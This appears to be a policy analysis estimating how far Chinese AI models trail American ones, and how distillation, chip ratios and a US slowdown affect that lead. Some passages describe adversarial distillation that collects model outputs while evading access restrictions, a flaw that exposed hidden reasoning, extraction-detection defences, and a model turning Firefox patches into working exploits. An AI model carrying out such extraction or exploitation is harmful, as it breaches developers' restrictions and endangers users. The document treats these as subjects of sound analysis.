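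Artificial Analysis publishes another popular ranking, which combines nine tests of economically useful work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. On this index, scaling01 found that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind at its launch, less than a third of the gap on the ECI. Agent tasks and short programming problems, both of which Chinese models are good at, make up 58% of the index, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability.

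K3 fell from third in July to ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In late November Tom's Hardware gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47.

The gaps of 3 points and 18 points, measured three months apart, are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between. The newer tests, including one of how often a model makes things up, were harder on Chinese models. Moonshot's new model scored 13 points lower than its old one had in August, and most of that drop must come from the new method, since Moonshot is unlikely to have made its model that much worse. The American labs also improved their models that autumn, but we can't tell from the two totals how much of the difference is due to each cause.

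### What government testers found

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, and judged it about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that DeepSeek itself had compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old, so the developer's own tests implied a much smaller gap.

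CAISI used private tests, which is a reason to trust it more than DeepSeek on this point. But The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. CAISI also claims that the gap is widening, which is doubtful because the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed about the same. Even in CAISI's results, DeepSeek nearly matched the top American models in mathematics.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. It compared open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models on individual tasks and in simulated computer networks. The open models were four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. NDTV reports that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

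Lyptus Research, a group of safety researchers, gave models 291 hacking tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind the best closed ones. It measured the length of a task by how long a human expert would need, and found that the length the best models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, The Decoder reports. If so, open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

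These results agree quite well with Epoch's 6–7 months, even though the three groups used different tasks. The results differ on the trend. AISI saw the gap shrink during the first half of 2026, but Epoch's later figure is near the top of AISI's range.

### Why the true lead may be longer, or shorter

Some of the low estimates probably reflect Chinese labs' preparation for the tests. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compared models on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and on private ones. Hindustan Times reports that he found Chinese models four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. He thinks Chinese labs may "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. The ECI also relies on public benchmarks, so it may understate the American lead.

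Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent. None tested hacking, biology or handling very long texts. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

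Still, the Chinese models are useful in practice as well as good at benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and easy to use. The article also describes its writer's past doubts about whether such models were as good as they looked.

An average over many skills also hides large differences between them. GLM-5.2 scored 13 on long programming tasks, against 26 for Claude Opus 4.8, but 81 against 85 on tests of command-line work, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). K3 beat all the American models at designing web pages. In hacking, a single American release can add a lot to the lead. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

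The skills that matter most in a debate about pacing are those that could speed up AI research. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software on its own, and AI research consists largely of such work. If that is right, the American lead is shorter than average where it matters most. The results on long programming tasks suggest the opposite, since automated research would need models that can work for days without losing track of the task. Both can be right if Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones on short tasks and much worse on long ones.

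Epoch counts from the day a model is released, but labs use their models before that. Anthropic's staff could start using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. If American labs held every model back for three months and Chinese labs held theirs for one, release dates would make the American lead look two months too short. The ChinaTalk article adds two months, presented as a personal estimate, because American labs often hold back their best models and Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. scaling01 suggests that thorough safety testing in America could account for about one month.

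Chinese labs may also have better models than they show. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, says it is quite possible that the Chinese have very good private models, and calls it arrogant to assume otherwise. He gives no evidence of a particular model, but Chinese labs don't always publish as soon as they can. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk that people would use the model for hacking.

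The size of the American lead also depends on whether it is measured by the best model that exists or the best one that customers can use. In June 2026 the American government restricted access to Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone until the end of the month. During those weeks David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that GLM-5.2 was as good as the "currently available" American models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that he also put the American lead at six to nine months that month. The two statements are compatible because the lead included Fable 5, which customers temporarily could not use.

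Differences in model size can also hide part of the gap. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while scaling01 infers from remarks by the head of the software company Cursor that Opus 4.8 has around 1.5 trillion. If Moonshot needs a much bigger model to get similar results, it will need more chips to serve the same number of customers, and it already has fewer chips.

### A reasonable range

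The main estimates in months are below. They all look backward, and they date models by their public release.

| Measured by | Chinese models | Skills tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best model on each day, 2023–2025 | General | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Tveit Ihle | Models before GLM-5.2 | General, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Tveit Ihle | Models before GLM-5.2 | General, private tests | 8 to 10 |
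| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and others | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, on the ECI | Kimi K3 | General | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, on Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 | Mostly agents and coding | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

A lead of four to nine months in released models fits nearly all of this evidence, and six or seven months is a good single guess. The lowest row for K3 deserves little weight because it depends on one index with a narrow choice of tasks, measured in the week of a Chinese launch. The highest figures come from private tests, which are harder to prepare for but also harder for outsiders to check.

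The lead is probably longer when unreleased models are included, perhaps eight or nine months if ChinaTalk's two-month correction is right. That correction is the weakest number here, since only the labs know what they haven't released. Tom's Hardware expects the gap in released models to reach nine months as well, now that Chinese labs are losing access to chips and to the outputs of American models, but nobody has yet measured such a change.

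Knowing the exact size of the US lead would not be enough to work out who gains most from AI. Running GLM-5.3 on one of Artificial Analysis's tasks cost $0.68 in August, against $2.34 for Claude Opus 5, and many customers will accept a somewhat weaker model at that price. According to Geo News, GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models in usage in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But many American businesses avoid Chinese models because they worry about data security. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country, which benchmarks for language models don't measure.

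The benchmarks are an equally poor guide to military power. A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack six versions of the Firefox browser. Mozilla had published fixes for the security holes, but they had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 each.

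## Why is the lead in models shorter than the lead in chips suggests?

The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. Yet the American labs' released models are only six or seven months ahead. By a simple formula, a 16-fold advantage should be worth about a year, so Chinese labs seem to get several months of progress from something other than their own chips. Much of that progress probably comes from the American labs.

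### From a ratio of chips to a number of months

Models improve because developers use more chips and find training methods that get more out of each chip. Researchers combine the two into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A lab that doubles its chips and finds methods that need half as much compute for the same result quadruples its effective compute.

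Suppose a leading lab's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, and a follower always has 1/R as much. The follower reaches any given level once the leader has grown R-fold since passing it. If that takes T years, then g^T = R, and so

T = ln R / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For example, if physical compute grows fivefold each year and methods become three times as efficient each year, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year (g = 15). A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is then 12.3 months behind. Faster growth shortens the lead because the leader was at the follower's current level more recently. The table gives the lead in months for three compute ratios and three growth rates.

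| Leader's compute relative to follower's | g = 5 | g = 15 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 times | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| 16 times | 21 | 12 | 10 |

The growth rate is the weakest part of this estimate because it is the product of two uncertain numbers. Progress in methods is especially hard to measure because labs keep many of their methods secret. The 5 and the 3 are round figures chosen for illustration. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and using 4 instead of 5 gives a lead of 13 months.

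The lead grows much more slowly than the ratio. At g = 15, doubling the American advantage adds only three months, whether the ratio goes from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100. Anthropic says that closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. By this formula, a 12-month lead requires a ratio of 15 to 1, and a 24-month lead requires 225 to 1.

The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that both sides use the same share of their compute to build models. RAND points out that a country's total compute also has to cover deployment, so the ratio of totals may differ from the ratio in development. If American labs put half their compute into development and Chinese labs, with fewer customers to serve, put in 70%, an overall ratio of 16 to 1 would be about 11 to 1 in development. That would shorten the predicted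 lead by only a month and a half.

Whether 16 to 1 is the right starting ratio matters more. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 between individual labs, compute alone predicts a lag of about six months. That is nearly what researchers have measured, so there is no discrepancy left to explain.

That ratio may be right for a large company such as Alibaba, but it cannot be right for the start-ups behind several of the best Chinese models. MiniMax and Zhipu each had, on average, less than a twentieth of Anthropic's compute budget in 2025. The formula puts such a lab more than 13 months behind, but Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was only six or seven months behind in hacking.

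Hidden chips could explain some of this. CFR reports that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If Chinese labs have more compute than anyone has counted, the true ratio of American to Chinese compute is lower, and Chinese labs have less of a gap to make up by other means.

### The Institute for Progress's estimate

The best-known attempt to explain the difference comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). According to ChinaTalk, IFP used its 16-to-1 ratio and the way capabilities have risen with compute in the past to conclude that compute alone should put American labs about 13 months ahead, which corresponds to a g of about 13. IFP then estimated that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months through adversarial distillation, meaning distillation that the American labs forbid. The remaining 6.5 months agree with the measured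 gap.

80,000 Hours says distillation has the same effect as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That would cut the US advantage in compute from 16 times to 4 times, which halves the lead in time whatever the growth rate, because 4 is the square root of 16. If distillation were worth only a doubling of compute, it would save Chinese labs a little over three months, and if it were worth an eightfold increase, almost ten.

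The agreement with the measured gap is weaker support than it looks, because both the lead from compute and the gap itself are uncertain. At growth rates between 5 and 30, the lead from compute alone could be ten to 21 months, which leaves three to 14 months for distillation and other factors to explain. If Chinese models are eight to ten months behind, as Tveit Ihle found on private tests, IFP's 13-month figure leaves only three to five months to explain.

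Other estimates provide little independent support. ChinaTalk says they fall in a similar range but vary a good deal. One comes from Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But his centre is affiliated with IFP, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*.

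### What a model can learn from another model

Reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, takes a lot of compute because the model learns by trial and error. Distillation avoids some of that work. The developer asks a stronger model many questions, keeps the answers and any reasoning that comes with them, and trains its own model to produce similar text.

IFP calibrated its estimate partly on experiments in which DeepSeek used the outputs of its model R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. According to Epoch AI, the smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97.3% for R1. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, it scored 62.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing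 would get about 25%.

Epoch also compared the distilled models with ordinary ones to see how much pre-training compute distillation had saved. The distilled models needed several times less compute for GPQA and at least a hundred times less for MATH, so a calibration on R1 can give very different answers depending on the test. IFP's factor of four is in line with the GPQA result, which is the more cautious choice and probably the better one, because GPQA depends more on broad knowledge that a small model can't pick up from worked solutions.

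R1 is also an imperfect comparison because DeepSeek owned the model and its full reasoning, whereas a lab that distils Claude can use only what Anthropic lets customers see.

Epoch looked for evidence beyond R1 and found little. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Its developers also used techniques other than distillation, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's small "mini" models are another clue, since people who compared answers preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. From this, Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller but doesn't close it. IFP's figure of a fourfold gain fits that guess, though both rely heavily on R1.

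A lab still needs its own chips to train a model on the outputs it collects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, notes that the result depends on both the compute available to train the new model and the number of outputs the lab can get.

Some people who build models think the effect of distillation is overstated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that labs mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and that the big gains in capability come from the reinforcement learning. Beren's company, Zyphra, distils because it is much cheaper and less trouble than paying people to write examples. Chinese labs could hire Chinese experts to write them instead. If Beren is right, losing access to American outputs would raise Chinese labs' costs and delay them somewhat, but perhaps by far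 less than six months.

But the preparation helps the training that follows, because a model can't learn from rewards until it sometimes solves the problem. A good starting point therefore means far fewer failed attempts. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford makes a similar point about research, that a lab that has distilled a strong model also has a better tool for developing the next one.

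### The labs' accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through 16 million exchanges. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding. Epoch AI says those exchanges may have given MiniMax 100 billion tokens, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

The numbers in Anthropic's September report were much larger. Hindustan Times reports that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba collected 151 million of them in three months, mainly on software engineering and long tasks. If its messages were as long as MiniMax's, Alibaba collected over a trillion tokens.

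Other American companies have made similar complaints. The AI policy researcher Toner (2026) cited disclosures by OpenAI and Google alongside Anthropic's in written testimony to the Senate. Just Security reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing software to collect outputs from American models and get round its access restrictions. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, in the words of The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

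Most of these figures come from companies that compete with the Chinese labs, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also wants Congress to make distillation on this scale illegal. Some evidence doesn't depend on the companies' records. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. But a model could pick up those names without deliberate distillation, because the internet is now full of text from American chatbots.

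Even if every message is real, the totals don't show how much Chinese labs gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that most distillation is fairly benign. Developers often use another company's model to clean up data they already have, which takes many tokens and yields only a few good ones. It calls the impact of the campaigns in Anthropic's February report "very mixed", though the labs may have used Claude in ways that Anthropic didn't detect. The Council on Foreign Relations says distillation saves DeepSeek "hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars" in research costs, a range too wide to convert into months.

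The best Chinese models have trailed by a steady few months since early 2025. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that a regular cycle of distilling and releasing explains this better than independent work would. But the formula above predicts a steady lag even without distillation, as long as the ratio of compute and the growth rate stay about the same, and Epoch AI suspects that this is what happened. The steady lag therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

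Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai criticizes the accusers, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had set up for safety research and whose stated purpose never included curbing competitors. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Beijing has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Neither the criticism nor the threat shows whether the distillation took place.

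Chinese labs differ in their use of distillation. The blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs, objects to the claim that "China, the entire country" distils, since Anthropic's February report named only three of the country's many labs, though by September the accusations covered several more. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly to avoid trouble with the White House, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. A former ByteDance researcher told the same newsletter that a shortage of chips and good data had led some labs to distil Claude "just to be fast".

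### Copied methods, moving staff and cheaper data

Distillation is only one advantage of being behind. Chinese labs can also learn which methods worked for the Americans, hire people who used them, buy training data after its price has fallen, and steal secrets. These are all forms of fast following, which ChinaTalk compares to riding close behind another cyclist to save energy. ChinaTalk suspects that fast following is worth more than the 6.5 months IFP attributes to distillation.

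A lab that is behind can save a lot of money because most research spending goes on finding out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of models it released. A lab that already knew what worked could in principle avoid most of the other $4.5 billion.

Knowing that something is possible helps other labs catch up, because it tells them where to put their effort. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several labs built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1, in 2024.

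Copying also has limits. Epoch AI notes that even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't skip the experiments. Knowledge also travels in both directions. American researchers read Chinese papers and can download Chinese models, and researchers move from poorer labs to richer ones as well as from richer to poorer.

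Epoch therefore doubts that copying helps the follower much more than the leader. That is a fair answer to whether copying can cancel out a tenfold difference in compute, but it can lead readers to underestimate how much a follower would lose if it had to find every method itself.

The formula gives a rough estimate of that loss. Setting g = 15 assumes that the follower gets each year's threefold improvement in methods as soon as the leader does. Suppose instead that a Chinese lab discovered each method only when its models reached the level at which the American lab had discovered it. Its methods would then be as far behind as its models, and only the fivefold yearly growth in physical compute would help it catch up, so the lag would be 21 months rather than 12. On these assumptions, copying methods instantly shortens the lag by about eight months, not counting any effect of distillation.

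This is an upper limit, because Chinese researchers invent many methods themselves and no lab copies everything at once. But it shows how ChinaTalk could be right that fast following is worth more than 6.5 months, even if IFP's estimate of distillation is correct.

Data and training environments favour the follower more clearly. An environment is a simulated task, such as repairing a program, that a model can practise and be scored on. ChinaTalk says that frontier labs pay a premium for the newest environments, and that sellers often offer them more widely and far more cheaply months later. In its example, one of two identical labs waits a few months and pays a tenth of the price, so it gets the same training and has money left over for chips. The tenth is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have published enough prices to show by how many months this shortens the lead.

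### Do Chinese labs simply use their chips better?

Another explanation is that Chinese engineers get more out of less compute. They have good reason to try because their chips are scarce, and Brookings describes efficiency as one of their main aims. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. It also introduced GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, in which the developer grades several answers to the same question against one another. AI Under Heaven says Chinese labs lead the world in this kind of research.

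DeepSeek's R1 is the most famous example. Epoch AI estimates that it took about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. But DeepSeek built R1 after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, so fast following could also explain the saving.

If distillation explained none of the gap, Chinese labs would need methods about four times as efficient as American labs' methods at the same date. If methods become three times as efficient each year, that would put Chinese labs about 15 months ahead in methods. They would also have to keep this advantage while publishing much of their research and giving away their models.

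Chinese labs seem very unlikely to have kept up by finding new methods faster than American labs. Epoch AI argues that better-equipped labs should find new methods faster, because they can run more experiments and pay for the best people. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, though living costs in China are lower. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models and the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Some innovations also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which favours labs with more chips.

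Many of the Chinese improvements reduce the computing power needed to run models rather than to build them. That helps a lab with few chips serve its customers, and it helps somewhat with reinforcement learning, in which models generate a great deal of text. These improvements probably explain part of the gap between the formula's prediction and the test results, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

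Some of that gap may also come from the tests themselves, as Tveit Ihle's results suggested, and distillation could add to the problem. Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do better on familiar benchmarks than on other work. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a similar point in an April 2026 White House memo complaining about distillation. He wrote that distilled models appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

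### The new defences

American labs now make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning from customers and use classifiers to detect extraction attempts. They have also fixed a weakness, found in August, that exposed the hidden reasoning. Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses them.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90–99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%. This measures how well one defence withstands OpenAI's own testers, and doesn't show how much data Chinese labs still get. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's measures might cost it 5–7% of its revenue, which is some reason to believe that they restrict access.

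Cutting the data by 90% would not necessarily cut what Chinese labs gain by as much. A tenth of 180 million messages is 18 million, more than the total Anthropic reported in February. Even 1% would be 1.8 million messages. If they were as long as MiniMax's, they would contain about 14 billion tokens, over three times what it took to distil R1. But messages without the full reasoning are less useful, and matching today's frontier models takes far more data than matching R1 did.

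The defences also work better for some skills than for others. A lab can give a customer the answer to a mathematics problem and hide the reasoning, but a customer who asks for a program has to receive the program, and other developers can learn from it. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is where Chinese labs have gained most from American models. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. But Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek is already having to deal with losing access to hidden reasoning.

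The next year should show whether IFP is right. If distillation shortens the US lead by 6.5 months and the defences against it work, the gap in released models should grow from six or seven months towards 13. The gap can't grow by more than a month each month unless Chinese models get worse, so the full increase could not appear before the spring of 2027. If the gap barely changes, either the defences have failed or distillation mattered less than IFP thought.

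The government restricted chip rental in November, soon after the labs tightened their defences. Chinese labs would fall about three months further behind just from losing half their compute, so a wider gap alone won't show which measure caused it.

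## How much of the lead would a slowdown use up?

If Chinese labs kept up their present speed, American labs could work at half speed for about 13 months before losing their lead. If Chinese labs depend heavily on copying American progress, the same slowdown could last about twice as long. ChinaTalk argued in December 2026 that, because of this dependence, American labs could slow down and keep their lead more easily than many people think. That would strengthen the case for the United States to regulate its labs without waiting for an agreement with China.

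### If Chinese labs keep their present speed

It is easiest to measure both sides in months of progress at the old American speed. Suppose American labs are L months ahead and drop to a fraction p of that speed, while Chinese labs continue at the full speed. The lead shrinks by 1 − p months every month, so the number of months it lasts is

L / (1 − p)

If American labs stop altogether, a lead of 6.5 months lasts 6.5 months. If they slow to half speed, it lasts 13 months, and at three-quarters speed it lasts 26 months.

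The lead allows the same delay, 6.5 months, in all three cases. At half speed, American labs take 13 months to make 6.5 months of progress, so they get there 6.5 months late. At three-quarters speed, they take 26 months to make 19.5 months of progress, which is also 6.5 months late. In general, a lead of L months over an independent rival allows L months of delay, and the labs' speed, p, affects only how quickly they use it up. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is more than the lead allows.

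The labs can still choose when to use their lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the week after the employees' letter, argues that a month of delay is more useful late in AI development than early, because once AI systems do most of the research themselves, mistakes are more dangerous and the systems are good enough to help with safety work. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time AI can do all of a lab's software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start now. Slowing down early uses up lead that the labs may need later, but it also gives them time to improve their security before there is anything more valuable to steal.

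The baseline for "half speed" also matters. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed the letter, says he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Amodei seems to think similarly. In AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, he says that an international speed limit for self-improving AI that slowed it from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little.

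Suppose automated research could triple the speed of American labs and a rule limited them to one and a half times today's speed. They would be working at half their potential speed but would still increase their lead over a rival working at today's speed. The formula applies only if Chinese labs get the same acceleration.

### If Chinese labs depend on American progress

The Institute for Progress estimated that compute alone would leave Chinese labs 13 months behind, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. One simple way to express this is to put Chinese labs halfway between the current American position and where they would be with only their own compute, which is 13 months behind the path American labs were on before they slowed.

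Count from the point that Chinese labs could have reached alone when the slowdown begins. After t months their own path has moved from 0 to t, while American labs have moved from 13 to 13 + pt. Chinese labs are halfway between the two, so the gap is half the distance:

(13 − (1 − p)t) / 2

If American labs slow to half speed, the same 6.5-month lead now lasts 26 months, compared with 13 against an independent rival. It lasts longer because Chinese labs slow down too, to three-quarters of their old speed. After a year, American labs are still 3.5 months ahead, instead of half a month. If American labs stop completely, Chinese labs catch up in 13 months.

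AI Futures Project reached nearly the same figure. It puts the visible lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted, because so much Chinese progress comes from American models and methods. Both estimates assume that China depends on American work in this way, so neither independently confirms the other.

The formula is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has shown that Chinese progress works like an average, and the equal weights come from an estimate that could easily be wrong. The table shows the results for other weights, with the same visible lead of 6.5 months in every row.

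| Weight on the American position | Chinese lag on own compute (months) | Lead left after a year at half speed | How long the lead lasts at half speed | How long it lasts if American labs stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 6.5 |
| One quarter | 8.7 | 2 | 17 | 8.7 |
| One half | 13 | 3.5 | 26 | 13 |
| Two thirds | 19.5 | 4.5 | 39 | 19.5 |

If the government planned two years at half speed assuming a weight of one half, but the true weight was a quarter, Chinese labs would catch up after 17 months. After a year, the gap would be two months instead of the predicted three and a half. But researchers' estimates of today's gap differ by more than that month and a half, so the government might not notice in time.

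The formula also assumes that an American slowdown would affect Chinese labs at once. But they could keep learning for a while from the millions of messages they have already collected and the models that American labs have already released. If this material kept them at full speed for six months, the gap would shrink to 3.5 months by then and close 14 months later, so it would last 20 months in total instead of 26.

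Another mistake would be to count the months gained by blocking distillation as extra time for a slowdown. Amodei and others want American labs to block distillation so that the lead grows and leaves more room for pacing. In this illustration, blocking it completely would immediately widen the gap from 6.5 to 13 months. At half speed, however, the lead would last 26 months with or without distillation, because Chinese labs would draw level when their own compute brought them there. Blocking distillation would keep American labs further ahead until then, which may matter a lot, but it wouldn't delay the date when Chinese labs catch up. Tighter chip controls could delay it, because they slow the progress that Chinese labs make on their own.

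The autumn of 2026 provided a rough test of how much Chinese labs depend on copying American models, because American labs made their models harder to copy. Reuters' sources, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. The release was delayed, and one of them said the new safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The model was to have about 3 trillion parameters. In the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters but, the company says, performs like a model three or four times that size. So Z.ai could still improve its existing models, even if the flagship was late.

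VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot says changes to K3's architecture improved the model and denies that distillation was responsible. Moonshot is more worried about chips. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that if it lost all its overseas compute, the time between major releases could grow from about six months to a year or more, and that K4 might not arrive until mid-2027.

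Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that losing access to American models' outputs would affect Chinese labs' post-training, and therefore their next intermediate releases, while losing rented chips would affect the big pre-training runs behind later flagship models. If he is right, an American slowdown would affect Chinese labs' smaller updates before their flagships.

These reports suggest some dependence, but they come mostly from anonymous sources and don't estimate how much of each delay came from lost distillation. mtslive's *America First* argued in August that pacing American labs alone might slow the whole world, but acknowledged that this was speculation. It suggests measuring what proportion of each foreign model's abilities derives from public American models. That proportion would be the weight in the table, but nobody has a good figure for it.

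Dependence can also take forms that such a measurement would miss. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. American labs had shown that language models were worth the investment, and Chinese labs would still know that if American labs slowed down now.

### Capping the compute for new models

Much of the debate is about what a government would restrict. ChinaTalk credits the AI Futures Project, Parrack and Anton Leicht of Carnegie with laying out how the United States might pace AI development, and it sorts the many proposals into two scenarios. In one, the government limits what labs may use to build models, such as compute or AI researchers. In the other, labs keep building but hold new models back longer for safety tests. ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs to use up a chunk of the lead, but probably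 not all of it.

Each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a lab can give up a large share of its chips and lose only a few months. By the conversion formula, if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, halving the compute that American labs use for development sets them back about three months. The compute ratio falls from 16:1 to 8:1, and the lead that compute alone would give falls from 12 months to nine. If distillation kept halving the remaining lead, the gap in released models would shrink by only a month and a half.

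The loss is five months if effective compute grows fivefold a year and two and a half months if it grows 30-fold. The starting ratio matters more than the growth rate because it determines how much lead there is to lose. The table assumes 15-fold growth and shows the lead from compute alone, in rounded months. A minus sign means American labs would be behind.

| Development compute that American labs keep | Months lost | Lead left from 16:1 | Lead left from 9:1 | Lead left from 3.5:1 |
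|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| One half | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| One quarter | 6 | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| One fifth | 7 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| One tenth | 10 | 2 | 0 | −5 |

With a 16:1 advantage in compute, American labs could give up three-quarters of their development compute and still be six months ahead. At 3.5:1, Parrack's figure for one leading American lab against one Chinese lab, the same cut would put them slightly behind. Both ratios put the United States ahead today, but whether it would stay ahead under a severe government cap depends on how the chips are counted.

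A cap on the *share* of compute sets a lab back by these months only once. When the lab's total compute grows fivefold, the permitted half also grows fivefold, so after the initial setback the lab progresses about as fast as before.

If a cap on the *quantity* of compute held American labs to their present number of chips while Chinese labs increased theirs fivefold a year, the 16:1 American advantage would be gone in 21 months. If export controls held Chinese growth to a doubling each year, the advantage would last four years. A fixed quantity is probably easier for inspectors to check, but the government would have to keep raising it.

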